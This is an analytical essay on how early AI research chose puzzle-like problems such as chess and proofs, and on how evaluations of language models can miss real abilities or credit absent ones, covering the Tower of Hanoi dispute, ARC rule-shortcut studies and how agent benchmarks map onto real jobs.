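Shannon's program looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, makes small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement, and subtracts the opponent's total. It then chooses the move that leaves it with the highest score after the opponent's most damaging reply. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Readers who have followed this procedure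 can test Turing's remark by checking how tempted they still are to call it thinking.

Proofs had the same advantages. In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, which searched through a tree of intermediate goals for a proof, using rules of thumb to ignore unpromising branches. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was shorter than theirs. By 1963, James Slagle had written a program that solved integration problems from first-year calculus. The results of all these programs were easy to check. The rules of chess determine whether a king is in checkmate, the rules of logic determine whether each line of a proof follows, and differentiating the answer to an integral should give back the original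 function.

Brooks argues that the available computers also influenced the choice. Search was easy to program, especially after John McCarthy invented the programming language Lisp, in which a dozen lines could replace many hundreds in the older machine-level languages. Computers also got faster every year, so the same programs could search further and their makers could feel they were making progress. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared all four known chess programs, which had played six games in total. All four used the basic method described above, as did the best program of 1991. Turing had seen chess as a way to study human thought, but by 1991 hardly anyone would have called a chess program a good model of it.

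The influence of prestige on this choice is harder to document. Brooks later wrote that early AI research identified intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, integration and proving theorems, and ignored what four-year-olds do without effort. He was a critic writing decades afterwards, so this is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Better evidence is that Shannon chose chess partly because people already regarded it as thinking, and the people whose opinion mattered to him were presumably much like him.

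### The ant and the lamppost

Simon had a theory that would justify starting with puzzles. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he observed that an ant's path looks complicated mostly because the ground is complicated, while the ant itself may be following simple rules. The details of its cells and molecules may hardly affect its behaviour, so a machine with quite different parts could behave in much the same way. Simon then made the same claim about people, writing that a man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of his behaviour comes from his surroundings. If that is right, a program with a few good rules for solving puzzles may already contain much of what intelligence consists of.

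Weizenbaum (1975) quoted the passage at length to attack it. Simon's evidence came mainly from psychology laboratories, where people solved arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits, memorised things, learned concepts and performed language tasks. Weizenbaum replied in Partisan Review that none of this could test a claim about the whole man. He argued that Simon should have looked where the claim might fail, for instance at people in grief or undergoing a profound religious experience. Because such experiences don't suit laboratory methods, he compared the theorist to a man who lost his keys in the dark but keeps searching under "the lamppost he himself has erected".

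On this account, the theorist's choice of methods determines what he can find, and he then takes whatever he finds as confirmation. Weizenbaum concluded that Simon and his colleagues would never see the hypothesis refuted.

Weizenbaum overstates this. The laboratory results could have gone against Simon, for example if people had turned out to need an elaborate set of rules for even the simplest puzzles. Weizenbaum also quotes Simon unfairly. In his version, Simon believes that the hypothesis "holds even for the whole man", but in the book Simon goes on to say that it may be more prudent to begin with thinking alone. However, Simon also prefers to count a person's stock of memories as part of the environment rather than the person. This helps Weizenbaum's case, because almost anyone will look simple if everything they have learned belongs to their surroundings.

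When Weizenbaum told the streetlight joke, two pages earlier in the Partisan Review essay, he called it useless to blame science for searching where the light is, because "what is sought can be found only where there is illumination". He added that a searcher sometimes even finds a new source of light inside the lit circle. He cared about how large the circle was and whether the searcher remembered the darkness outside it. So he could hardly object to Simon's starting with puzzles, but he did object to Simon's treating the view from there as a view of the whole man.

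### What a one-year-old can do

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years and therefore feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, similarly wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". If so, the early researchers made an observer's mistake when they judged a task's difficulty by how hard it felt.

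*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) uses the history of life to argue where AI researchers should look for intelligence. Brooks dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish to 550 million years ago and people in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. On these dates, people have existed for 0.07% of the history of life, and writing for about a millionth of it. Brooks infers that reason and language are "rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense a changing world, and that sensing and moving are the harder part. Turing had similarly guessed that the brain uses only a very small fraction of its storage for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for visual impressions. He thought this was good news because it meant a program for his game could be small.

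The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because the time a step took to evolve doesn't show why it took that long. Eyes evolved many times and human language, as far as anyone knows, only once, which could just as well mean that language was the difficult step. Brooks considers a related objection, that evolution sped up once it had produced symbols, so AI researchers might skip the slow part and start with symbols. He answers that robots based on symbols performed worse than robots like his, which connected sensors directly to movement. His toy cars Tom and Jerry could wander, avoid obstacles and follow moving objects using a single chip with 256 logic gates. These results are good evidence about robots but weak evidence about programs that prove theorems, which don't need to move around.

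Early work on computer vision supports him better. In 1963, a program by Lawrence Roberts turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched them to stored shapes. According to Brooks, people who saw the results thought this was a natural way for a machine to see. But Roberts had controlled the lighting, painted the blocks well and chosen the background with care, and extracting reliable line drawings from ordinary scenes proved very difficult.

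The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from 1965 onwards, called the general mistake the first-step fallacy, a phrase he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume from an early success that more of the same will lead to the goal. Designers tested the first mobile robots, for example, in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved, apparently assuming that they could deal with a changing world later. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended these systems that way. For one of them, the Stanford Cart, the only thing that changed was the angle of the sun, and the moving shadows were enough to make it lose track of its position.

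The objection also applies to Brooks, because a robot that behaves like an insect is a first step too. Kirsh, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agrees that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argues that a creature without concepts can go only so far. Concepts make some kinds of perception, learning and control possible and others much easier to compute.

Early success with a method is still some evidence that it will work on the next problem, provided that the two problems are alike. Brooks saw that Go differed from chess because it has far more possible moves and nobody could write a good scoring rule for its positions. He predicted in 1991 that faster computers alone would not make the chess method work for Go. He was right. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on neural networks that had learned to judge positions from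 millions of examples.

### When a solved task stops counting

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. People faced the choice Shannon had described, and many narrowed their concept of thinking. This is an example of the "AI effect", in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

The historian Pamela McCorduck saw the effect throughout the history of the field. Each time someone got a computer to do something new, critics said that it wasn't thinking. She thought they were changing their standard for what counts as thinking. Brooks similarly remarked that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as just computation.

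Turing predicted this dismissal in 1948, and his remark also suggests why it is a poor argument. He thought people would react the same way to a brain if they could watch it work. If understanding a mechanism were enough to show that it isn't intelligent, then fully understanding the brain would show that people aren't intelligent either.

The AI researcher François Chollet has offered a more charitable explanation. Observers expected a machine that played chess well to have broad abilities, because a person needs them to become good at the game. The intelligence was in the programmers, who studied chess, worked out a way to play it and wrote that method down as a program. When the machine became good at chess and nothing else, observers learned that chess was a bad test for machines.

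Chollet's explanation seems to fit Deep Blue better. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but couldn't play draughts, and decades of work on chess search did little for translation, one of the problems Shannon had hoped it would help solve. People who changed their minds about chess were responding to evidence. McCorduck's complaint does apply to anyone who sets a test, sees a machine pass it, and withdraws the test without saying what they learned.

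Chollet's explanation works less well for systems that learn, and worst of all when they produce something new. Programmers can't have written down a proof that nobody had found. (Whether the system that found it is intelligent by Chollet's own definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills, is a further question.)

### The early choices, seen from 2026

AI systems have now settled major open problems in mathematics, and programs have checked some of the proofs line by line. The founders were therefore right to look at proof, a field in which machines could eventually do extraordinary things and people could recognise them. Dreyfus's doubt that early AI was on the way to anything at all now looks mistaken.

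His narrower point still holds, because the systems that later succeeded were built by a different method. Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb by hand. Engineers built today's systems by training neural networks to predict text and then rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a program could check. This is closer to Turing's other proposal of 1950, a "child machine" that a teacher would educate with rewards, punishments and instructions in language. Easy checking is the part of the early work on proofs that lasted, and it is a fair example of the new source of light that Weizenbaum said a searcher sometimes finds.

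Researchers had neglected neural networks for much of this time. Minsky wrote his doctoral thesis on a model of the brain, but by 1956 he was working more on symbolic search. His 1963 bibliography of AI still included neuroscience and early neural networks. Brooks reports that over the next 25 years, problem-solving by search crowded such work out of what its practitioners called AI. So the early researchers had chosen a good problem, but their preference for one kind of solution probably delayed the methods that eventually worked on it.

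Brooks's own claims have a mixed record. He thought that typed input and output were a dead end, and that a machine needed a body before it could reason properly. Systems that learned mathematics largely from text make this hard to defend. He could reply that the machines got their grounding second-hand, from text written by people with bodies, but that would concede that a machine doesn't need sensors of its own. His claim that perception and movement are a separate and difficult problem has held up much better. Robots have improved a great deal, but none surpasses people at tidying an unfamiliar kitchen by as much as AI systems surpass them at proving theorems. A machine's ability to prove theorems is also not evidence that it could tidy a kitchen.

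Weizenbaum's objection to Simon also stands, since no theorem is relevant to whether a grieving person is a simple system. Even if we consider only thinking, the new systems are hard to use as evidence for Simon's hypothesis, because they contain billions of learned numbers and nobody would call them simple. A defender of Simon could answer that those numbers are a kind of memory, and so belong to the environment. That would rescue the hypothesis, but Weizenbaum thought that replies of this kind meant no evidence could ever count against it.

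## How do testers miss abilities that are there and see ones that are not?

People who saw Deep Blue win at chess and credited it with broad intelligence read too much into a good result. A tester can also read too much into a bad one, since a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, just as one who knows nothing may pass by cheating.

Cognitive scientists describe such cases with a distinction Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, the ability a system has, and performance, what it shows on a given occasion under given conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt both terms to machines without assuming that a machine knows anything. They define competence as the computational capacity to reach some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the system's behaviour comes to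 that standard.

They complain that AI researchers mostly apply the distinction in one direction, readily suspecting that a system with a high score lacks competence but seldom that one with a low score has it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, adds that critics have used the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics, which he thinks may be premature.

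### When the apparatus is the problem

Gibbons once seemed worse than other primates at pulling in food with a string. Their long, hooked fingers are suited to swinging through trees but make it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface. In 1967, the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problem.

Elephants seemed unable to recognise themselves in mirrors until 2006, when researchers at the Bronx Zoo gave three of them a mirror about two and a half metres high. One of the three, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head that she could see only in the mirror. The other two didn't, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't recognise themselves. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself and not want to remove a mark.

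*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar reversal about whether dogs have object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In one test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs did badly on it, so researchers concluded that they couldn't follow the hidden movement. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

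The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies younger than about nine months don't know a toy hidden under a cloth is still there, because they don't search for it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that many psychologists now think these babies do know. They may forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements.

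### Language models that fail for the wrong reason

Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight, in tests of language models. The tester takes every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability, and overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect the result but are not part of the ability. Millière and Rathkopf class this mistake as a form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging a non-human system by human ways of doing a task.

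Testers can miss an ability when the task makes an extra demand. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. In one test, they showed a model two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to reply with the number of the better one. In the other, they dropped the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. A language model gives a probability to any string of words, so one that is sensitive to grammar should give the correct sentence the higher probability. Models often did better on this second test.

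The question requires a model to make judgements about sentences, which is a separate skill from telling grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Similarly, young children speak grammatically long before they can reliably say which of two sentences is correct.

The way a model receives text can also hide its abilities. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding 100100100 and 999999, where the tokens don't line up with the digits. Models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this mismatch.

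A model may also fail a test because it does too little computation before answering. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, and one model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The phrase contains no information about the problems, and the model had not changed, so it must already have been able to solve many of those it had failed. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model build on them and do more than the fixed amount of computation available when it answers at once.

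Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network formed a general method while it still contained memorised answers, and its score on new sums stayed low until further training removed those answers. A tester who looked only at the scores would have missed the method.

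However, people can blame any failure on auxiliary factors. Someone who always does so has a belief that no evidence can count against, which was Weizenbaum's complaint about Simon. Hu and Frank avoided this problem by naming the extra demand, removing it and measuring the difference.

Testers can also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for defining mental abilities by the human example while exaggerating how good people are at them. Unequal test conditions can add to the exaggeration. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as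 well as people or better.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, broke down on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

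Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning, and suggested that current methods might be facing fundamental barriers.

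Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the researchers had mistaken limits on output for failures of reasoning. (The AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he had intended "obvious satire". Some of the objections are good all the same.)

The objection about length doesn't explain the main result. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000. A full solution for thirteen disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit, but twelve disks would need about 41,000 and eight only about 2,550. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

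Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with fifteen disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out. They had also probably seen the program many times, because it is a standard textbook exercise.

Lawsen's best objection concerns another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not solving it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a version that can be solved in eleven moves.

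Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, and they concluded that output limits were only part of the explanation.

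Small random errors could account for much of the rest. Suppose a solver makes each move correctly with probability 0.99. It completes the 31 moves for five disks without a mistake 73% of the time (0.99³¹), the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. Its scores would collapse as disks were added, even though it is equally reliable on every move. Breaking the task into short requests wouldn't prevent the collapse, because errors would still accumulate.

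*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its tests always used ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless, and varied the number of moves requested. The same collapse appeared, and its shape fitted the paper's model of accumulating errors.

Accumulating errors don't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, but they weaken the case that reasoning failed. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and nobody would conclude from one that they hadn't understood the puzzle. The suggestion of fundamental barriers also looks less plausible now, since AI systems trained in much the same way have settled major open problems in mathematics.

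### Clever Hans and ELIZA

In 1904, a German horse called Hans became famous as the first thinking animal. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to do sums, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent. Official investigators concluded that his abilities were genuine.

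The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither change should matter to a horse that can do arithmetic. Pfungst concluded that people's faces changed slightly when Hans reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw the change. Hans could still notice it when Pfungst tried to keep his own face still. So the earlier observers had credited Hans with arithmetic and missed his ability to read faces.

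Psychologists still find such cues in their experiments. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one shape pushed it up and, in other scenes, a different shape pushed it down. Most then reached for the helper, and the researchers inferred that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the babies preferred the shape that pushed the climber down. Mitchell recounts the argument that followed, up to a 2024 replication in 37 laboratories that found no significant preference for the helper.

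AI testers can give away answers too. A tester who rewords a question until a model gets it right may have put part of the answer into the question. Kojima's phrase is better evidence of a hidden ability because it was the same for every problem.

People also credit machines with understanding when nobody has given them a cue. In 1966, Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and turned a person's statements into questions, so a remark about a mother might lead to a question about the family. People confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

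The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding or feelings to a program because it produces human-sounding language. Mitchell compares it to seeing a photograph of a grinning monkey, which looks happy to most people although its expression signals terror. The effect matters more with today's models because they write far better than ELIZA did and have many of the abilities that fluent writing suggests. A tester can't tell from fluency alone which of those abilities a model has.

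People can also rate a text lower because they believe a machine wrote it. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak published experiments in which people described a difficult situation and received a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but a reply made them feel less heard if they believed it came from AI. That reaction may be reasonable, because feeling heard depends partly on whether anyone is listening. But if a label changed someone's rating of a translation or a proof, that would be a clear case of observer bias.

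### Altered alphabets

Some of the best-known arguments about whether language models can reason concern puzzles like this one: if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as or better than people on several kinds of analogy problem, including these.

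Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the model depended on familiar sequences from its training text, so they invented new alphabets. In an alphabet that begins q, f, m, c, t, for example, if qfm changes to qfc, then fmc should change to fmt. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

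Webb and his colleagues replied in 2024 that the new puzzles also required the models to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. They reported that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run a program to count the positions. Millière and Rathkopf mostly side with Webb's group. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, which probably makes it easier for them.

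The later result makes it hard to argue that the models couldn't recognize the analogy. But Lewis and Mitchell had still found a failure that the original test hadn't revealed, since GPT-3's high score suggested it could handle a new alphabet.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in which each puzzle tests a basic concept, such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between people and GPT-4 even on these simpler puzzles.

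Two years later, the best models were about as accurate as people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models to produce the grid and state the rule they had used. The researchers then judged whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers had intended. They gave the models the grids either as images or as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

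| Model | Correct grids (numbers) | Intended rule, among correct grids (numbers) | Correct grids (images) | Intended rule, among all puzzles (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as numbers, accuracy made the models look better than their rules did. In one puzzle, the solver was supposed to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary and were not supposed to matter. Accuracy made the models look worse than their rules did when the puzzles were given as images, because the models often stated the intended rule and then produced the wrong grid. In many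 cases, they had misjudged the grid's size.

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right. The researchers could classify the rules behind 81% of those correct answers, and 91% of the classified rules were the intended ones. If none of the unclassified rules were intended, people solved 54% of the puzzles with the intended rule, about the same as o3's 55% (it got 75.6% of the grids right, and used the intended rule for 72.7% of those). If all of them were intended, people's figure was 68%. People probably did better than o3, but comparing their 91% with o3's 73% makes the gap look more certain than it is.

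When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on a sample of puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of them, so one answer is a poor guide to how a model solves a puzzle. Nobody has tested whether people who saw numbers instead of colours would use the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they are challenging the claim that high scores show humanlike abstraction.

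### Strict and lenient testers

A tester who worries about shortcuts can demand more evidence before crediting a system with an ability, but will then miss more real abilities. Suppose a system with the ability passes each test of it with probability 0.9, a system without it passes with probability 0.3 by using a shortcut, and results on different tests are independent.

| What the tester requires | Chance of missing the ability in a system that has it | Chance of crediting a system that lacks it |
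|---|---|---|
| A pass on one test | 10% | 30% |
| A pass on any of five tests | 0.001% | 83% |
| A pass on all five tests | 41% | 0.2% |

Someone who tries one prompt after another until a model succeeds is using the lenient standard. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the strict standard to the original ARC puzzles. It tested whether five newer models could use each puzzle's rule in five ways: writing a program for it, recognising examples of it, inventing a new example, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from an output grid. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles on the ordinary test, but passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58%.

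The researchers acknowledge that part of this drop is arithmetic. They also didn't measure how often people would pass all five, so anyone who calls the models' scores unhumanlike risks anthropofabulation. The models' inconsistency is better evidence. When a model wrote a correct program for a rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. The model did each task in a separate session and couldn't look back at its program, but most of these mistakes can't have come from consistently applying the rule it had correctly written down.

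Raising the number of passes required makes testers less likely to see abilities that are absent but more likely to miss real ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Pfungst reduced both errors by finding conditions in which a horse that could count would behave differently from one that could read faces.

### Failure or a different competence?

Some unintended rules are plainly shortcuts. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often, sort them by their code numbers and choose the second. This gave the right answer, but recolouring the grid could make it fail because the rule ignores position.

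Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They imagine a model that adds numbers by a procedure no person uses. They argue that the model can add if the procedure works for new numbers, whereas a model that relies on a huge table of memorised sums can't. This seems right for addition, where everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer to a new problem.

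People don't always agree on the rule behind an ARC puzzle. Two programmers have each written software to generate more examples of the original puzzles. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a grey cell whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One programmer kept the grids that size, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the original examples. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on the second programmer's broader versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3%. They don't blame the models for this, because a solver would have little reason to infer the broader rules from the examples.

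A model may also use different concepts from the designers'. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles and examined how models represented them internally. If a model grouped the puzzles by some property, two puzzles that shared it should have more similar representations than two that didn't. For the best model, this was true in 73% of comparisons based on the operation involved (such as recolouring, removing or moving objects) and 64.5% of those based on the designers' concept (such as inside and outside). Chance would give 50%. The grouping by operation mostly remained when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so it probably reflects more than appearance.

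This suggests that the model had formed general categories of its own, but Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that it used them to solve the puzzles. It also solved the puzzles unreliably. Given ten test grids per puzzle, it solved at least one for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%.

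## What do AI benchmarks cover, and why those things?

Nearly half of the work in benchmarks for AI agents is computing or mathematics, fields that employ about 3% of American workers. Even a tester who interpreted every score correctly would learn little from those benchmarks about the abilities they leave out. Benchmarks also cover English far better than other languages. It is harder to say why benchmarks favor these areas, because people often have good reasons to test the tasks that are easiest to score.

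### Which jobs the tasks resemble

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark tasks with the work people do. It covers only benchmarks for agents, AI systems that work through a task in several steps, for instance by using a web browser. The researchers matched 72,342 tasks from 43 of these benchmarks to O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. O*NET groups occupations into 23 job families, such as legal work, and lists 41 activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information.

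They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, taking every task from the small benchmarks and usually about 300 from each large one. GPT-5 then listed every kind of work and every activity each task involved. One task could match several job families, which is presumably why there were 19,179 matches. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-5 about nine times in ten, but they graded its answers instead of classifying the tasks themselves, which may have made them more likely to agree.

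Computer and mathematical work had 8,622 matches, or 45%, according to the chart values in *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter article about the research. Wang and colleagues put that field's share of US employment at 7.6%, which looks like a mistake. Their own chart shows 5.2 million workers in the field, about 3.4% of the total, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) also lists 3.4%. The field's share of matches is therefore about thirteen times its share of jobs, rather than the six times implied by their figure.

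| Field | Share of benchmark matches | Share of US jobs | Approximate share of US pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.4% | 8% |
| Management | 1.4% or 3.5% | 7.2% | 13% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | – |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | – |

The shares of pay are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the chart's pay totals by about $10.5 trillion. That total is implied by the average wage of $67,920 in the bureau's figures for the year before, *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2024*. Management has two figures because Wang and colleagues give 1.4% in their text, but the 676 matches in their chart would be 3.5%. By either figure, benchmarks badly neglect management, which pays more in total than any other field in the table.

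The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* exaggerates in describing computing as almost the only target. More than half of the matches are in other fields, and office work gets more than its share of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues are most concerned about neglected fields in which people already work on computers. They estimate that 88% of management tasks are digital, as are 71% in architecture and engineering and 70% in law. But these estimates come from a language model that had to label every task either digital or physical. Calming an angry employee is neither, so the 88% figure is probably higher than the share of a manager's job that an agent could do on a computer.

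Benchmarks cover work activities just as unevenly. "Working with Computers" alone had 6,840 matches, while guiding and motivating subordinates had none, and most other ways of dealing with people had few. Wang and colleagues stress that the two activities benchmarks test most, working with computers and getting information, account for only about 5% of employment. But they divided each job among 41 activities by importance, and nearly every job involves most of them, so an average pair would also get about 5% (2 ÷ 41). The activities with no tasks are better evidence of a gap than the 5% figure.

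A benchmark can cover many kinds of work with few tasks. GDPval, which OpenAI built to represent economically valuable work, has 220 tasks in the version that Wang and colleagues examined and covers 47.8% of job families. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from software projects, covers 13%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%. These percentages correspond to 11, 3 and 13 of the 23 job families, so ten families probably have no tasks.

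### What a map of jobs leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software is useful in many kinds of work, so an agent that programs well may help people far outside the software industry. If progress in programming carries over widely enough to other work, benchmark designers don't need to match the labour market job by job.

Employment is also an imperfect guide to intelligence. Parents use patience and foresight to raise their children, but employment statistics count childcare only when someone is paid to do it. A survey of occupations will also miss any ability that only machines have, because existing jobs consist of work that people can do.

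The method is also subject to the streetlight effect, because GPT-5 could classify only tasks described in words, and many robotics benchmarks specify the goal with a picture. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work and advise caution about the results for physical jobs.

How people choose to measure intelligence depends partly on what they value. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue this in *Making Intelligence* by comparing AI benchmarks with IQ tests. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that calling someone intelligent praises as well as describes them, as calling them "open-minded" does. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, and a test with a different purpose might have included different abilities.

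Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *JobBench* by a criterion less tied to money. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like an AI agent to take over each of their duties, and wrote 130 tasks for 35 occupations. Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against source material, whereas GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story from a ready-made packet of sources. The best of the 36 combinations of model and software that Li and colleagues tested scored 45.9%.

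But Li and colleagues also ranked the occupations by total wages, and they kept only duties that an agent could do digitally and a judge could score. They then discarded any task unless their trial agents had collectively satisfied more than 90% of its scoring rules. So even a benchmark built around workers' wishes leaves out work that is hard to score and most work that no current agent can do.

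### Languages, datasets and worn-out tests

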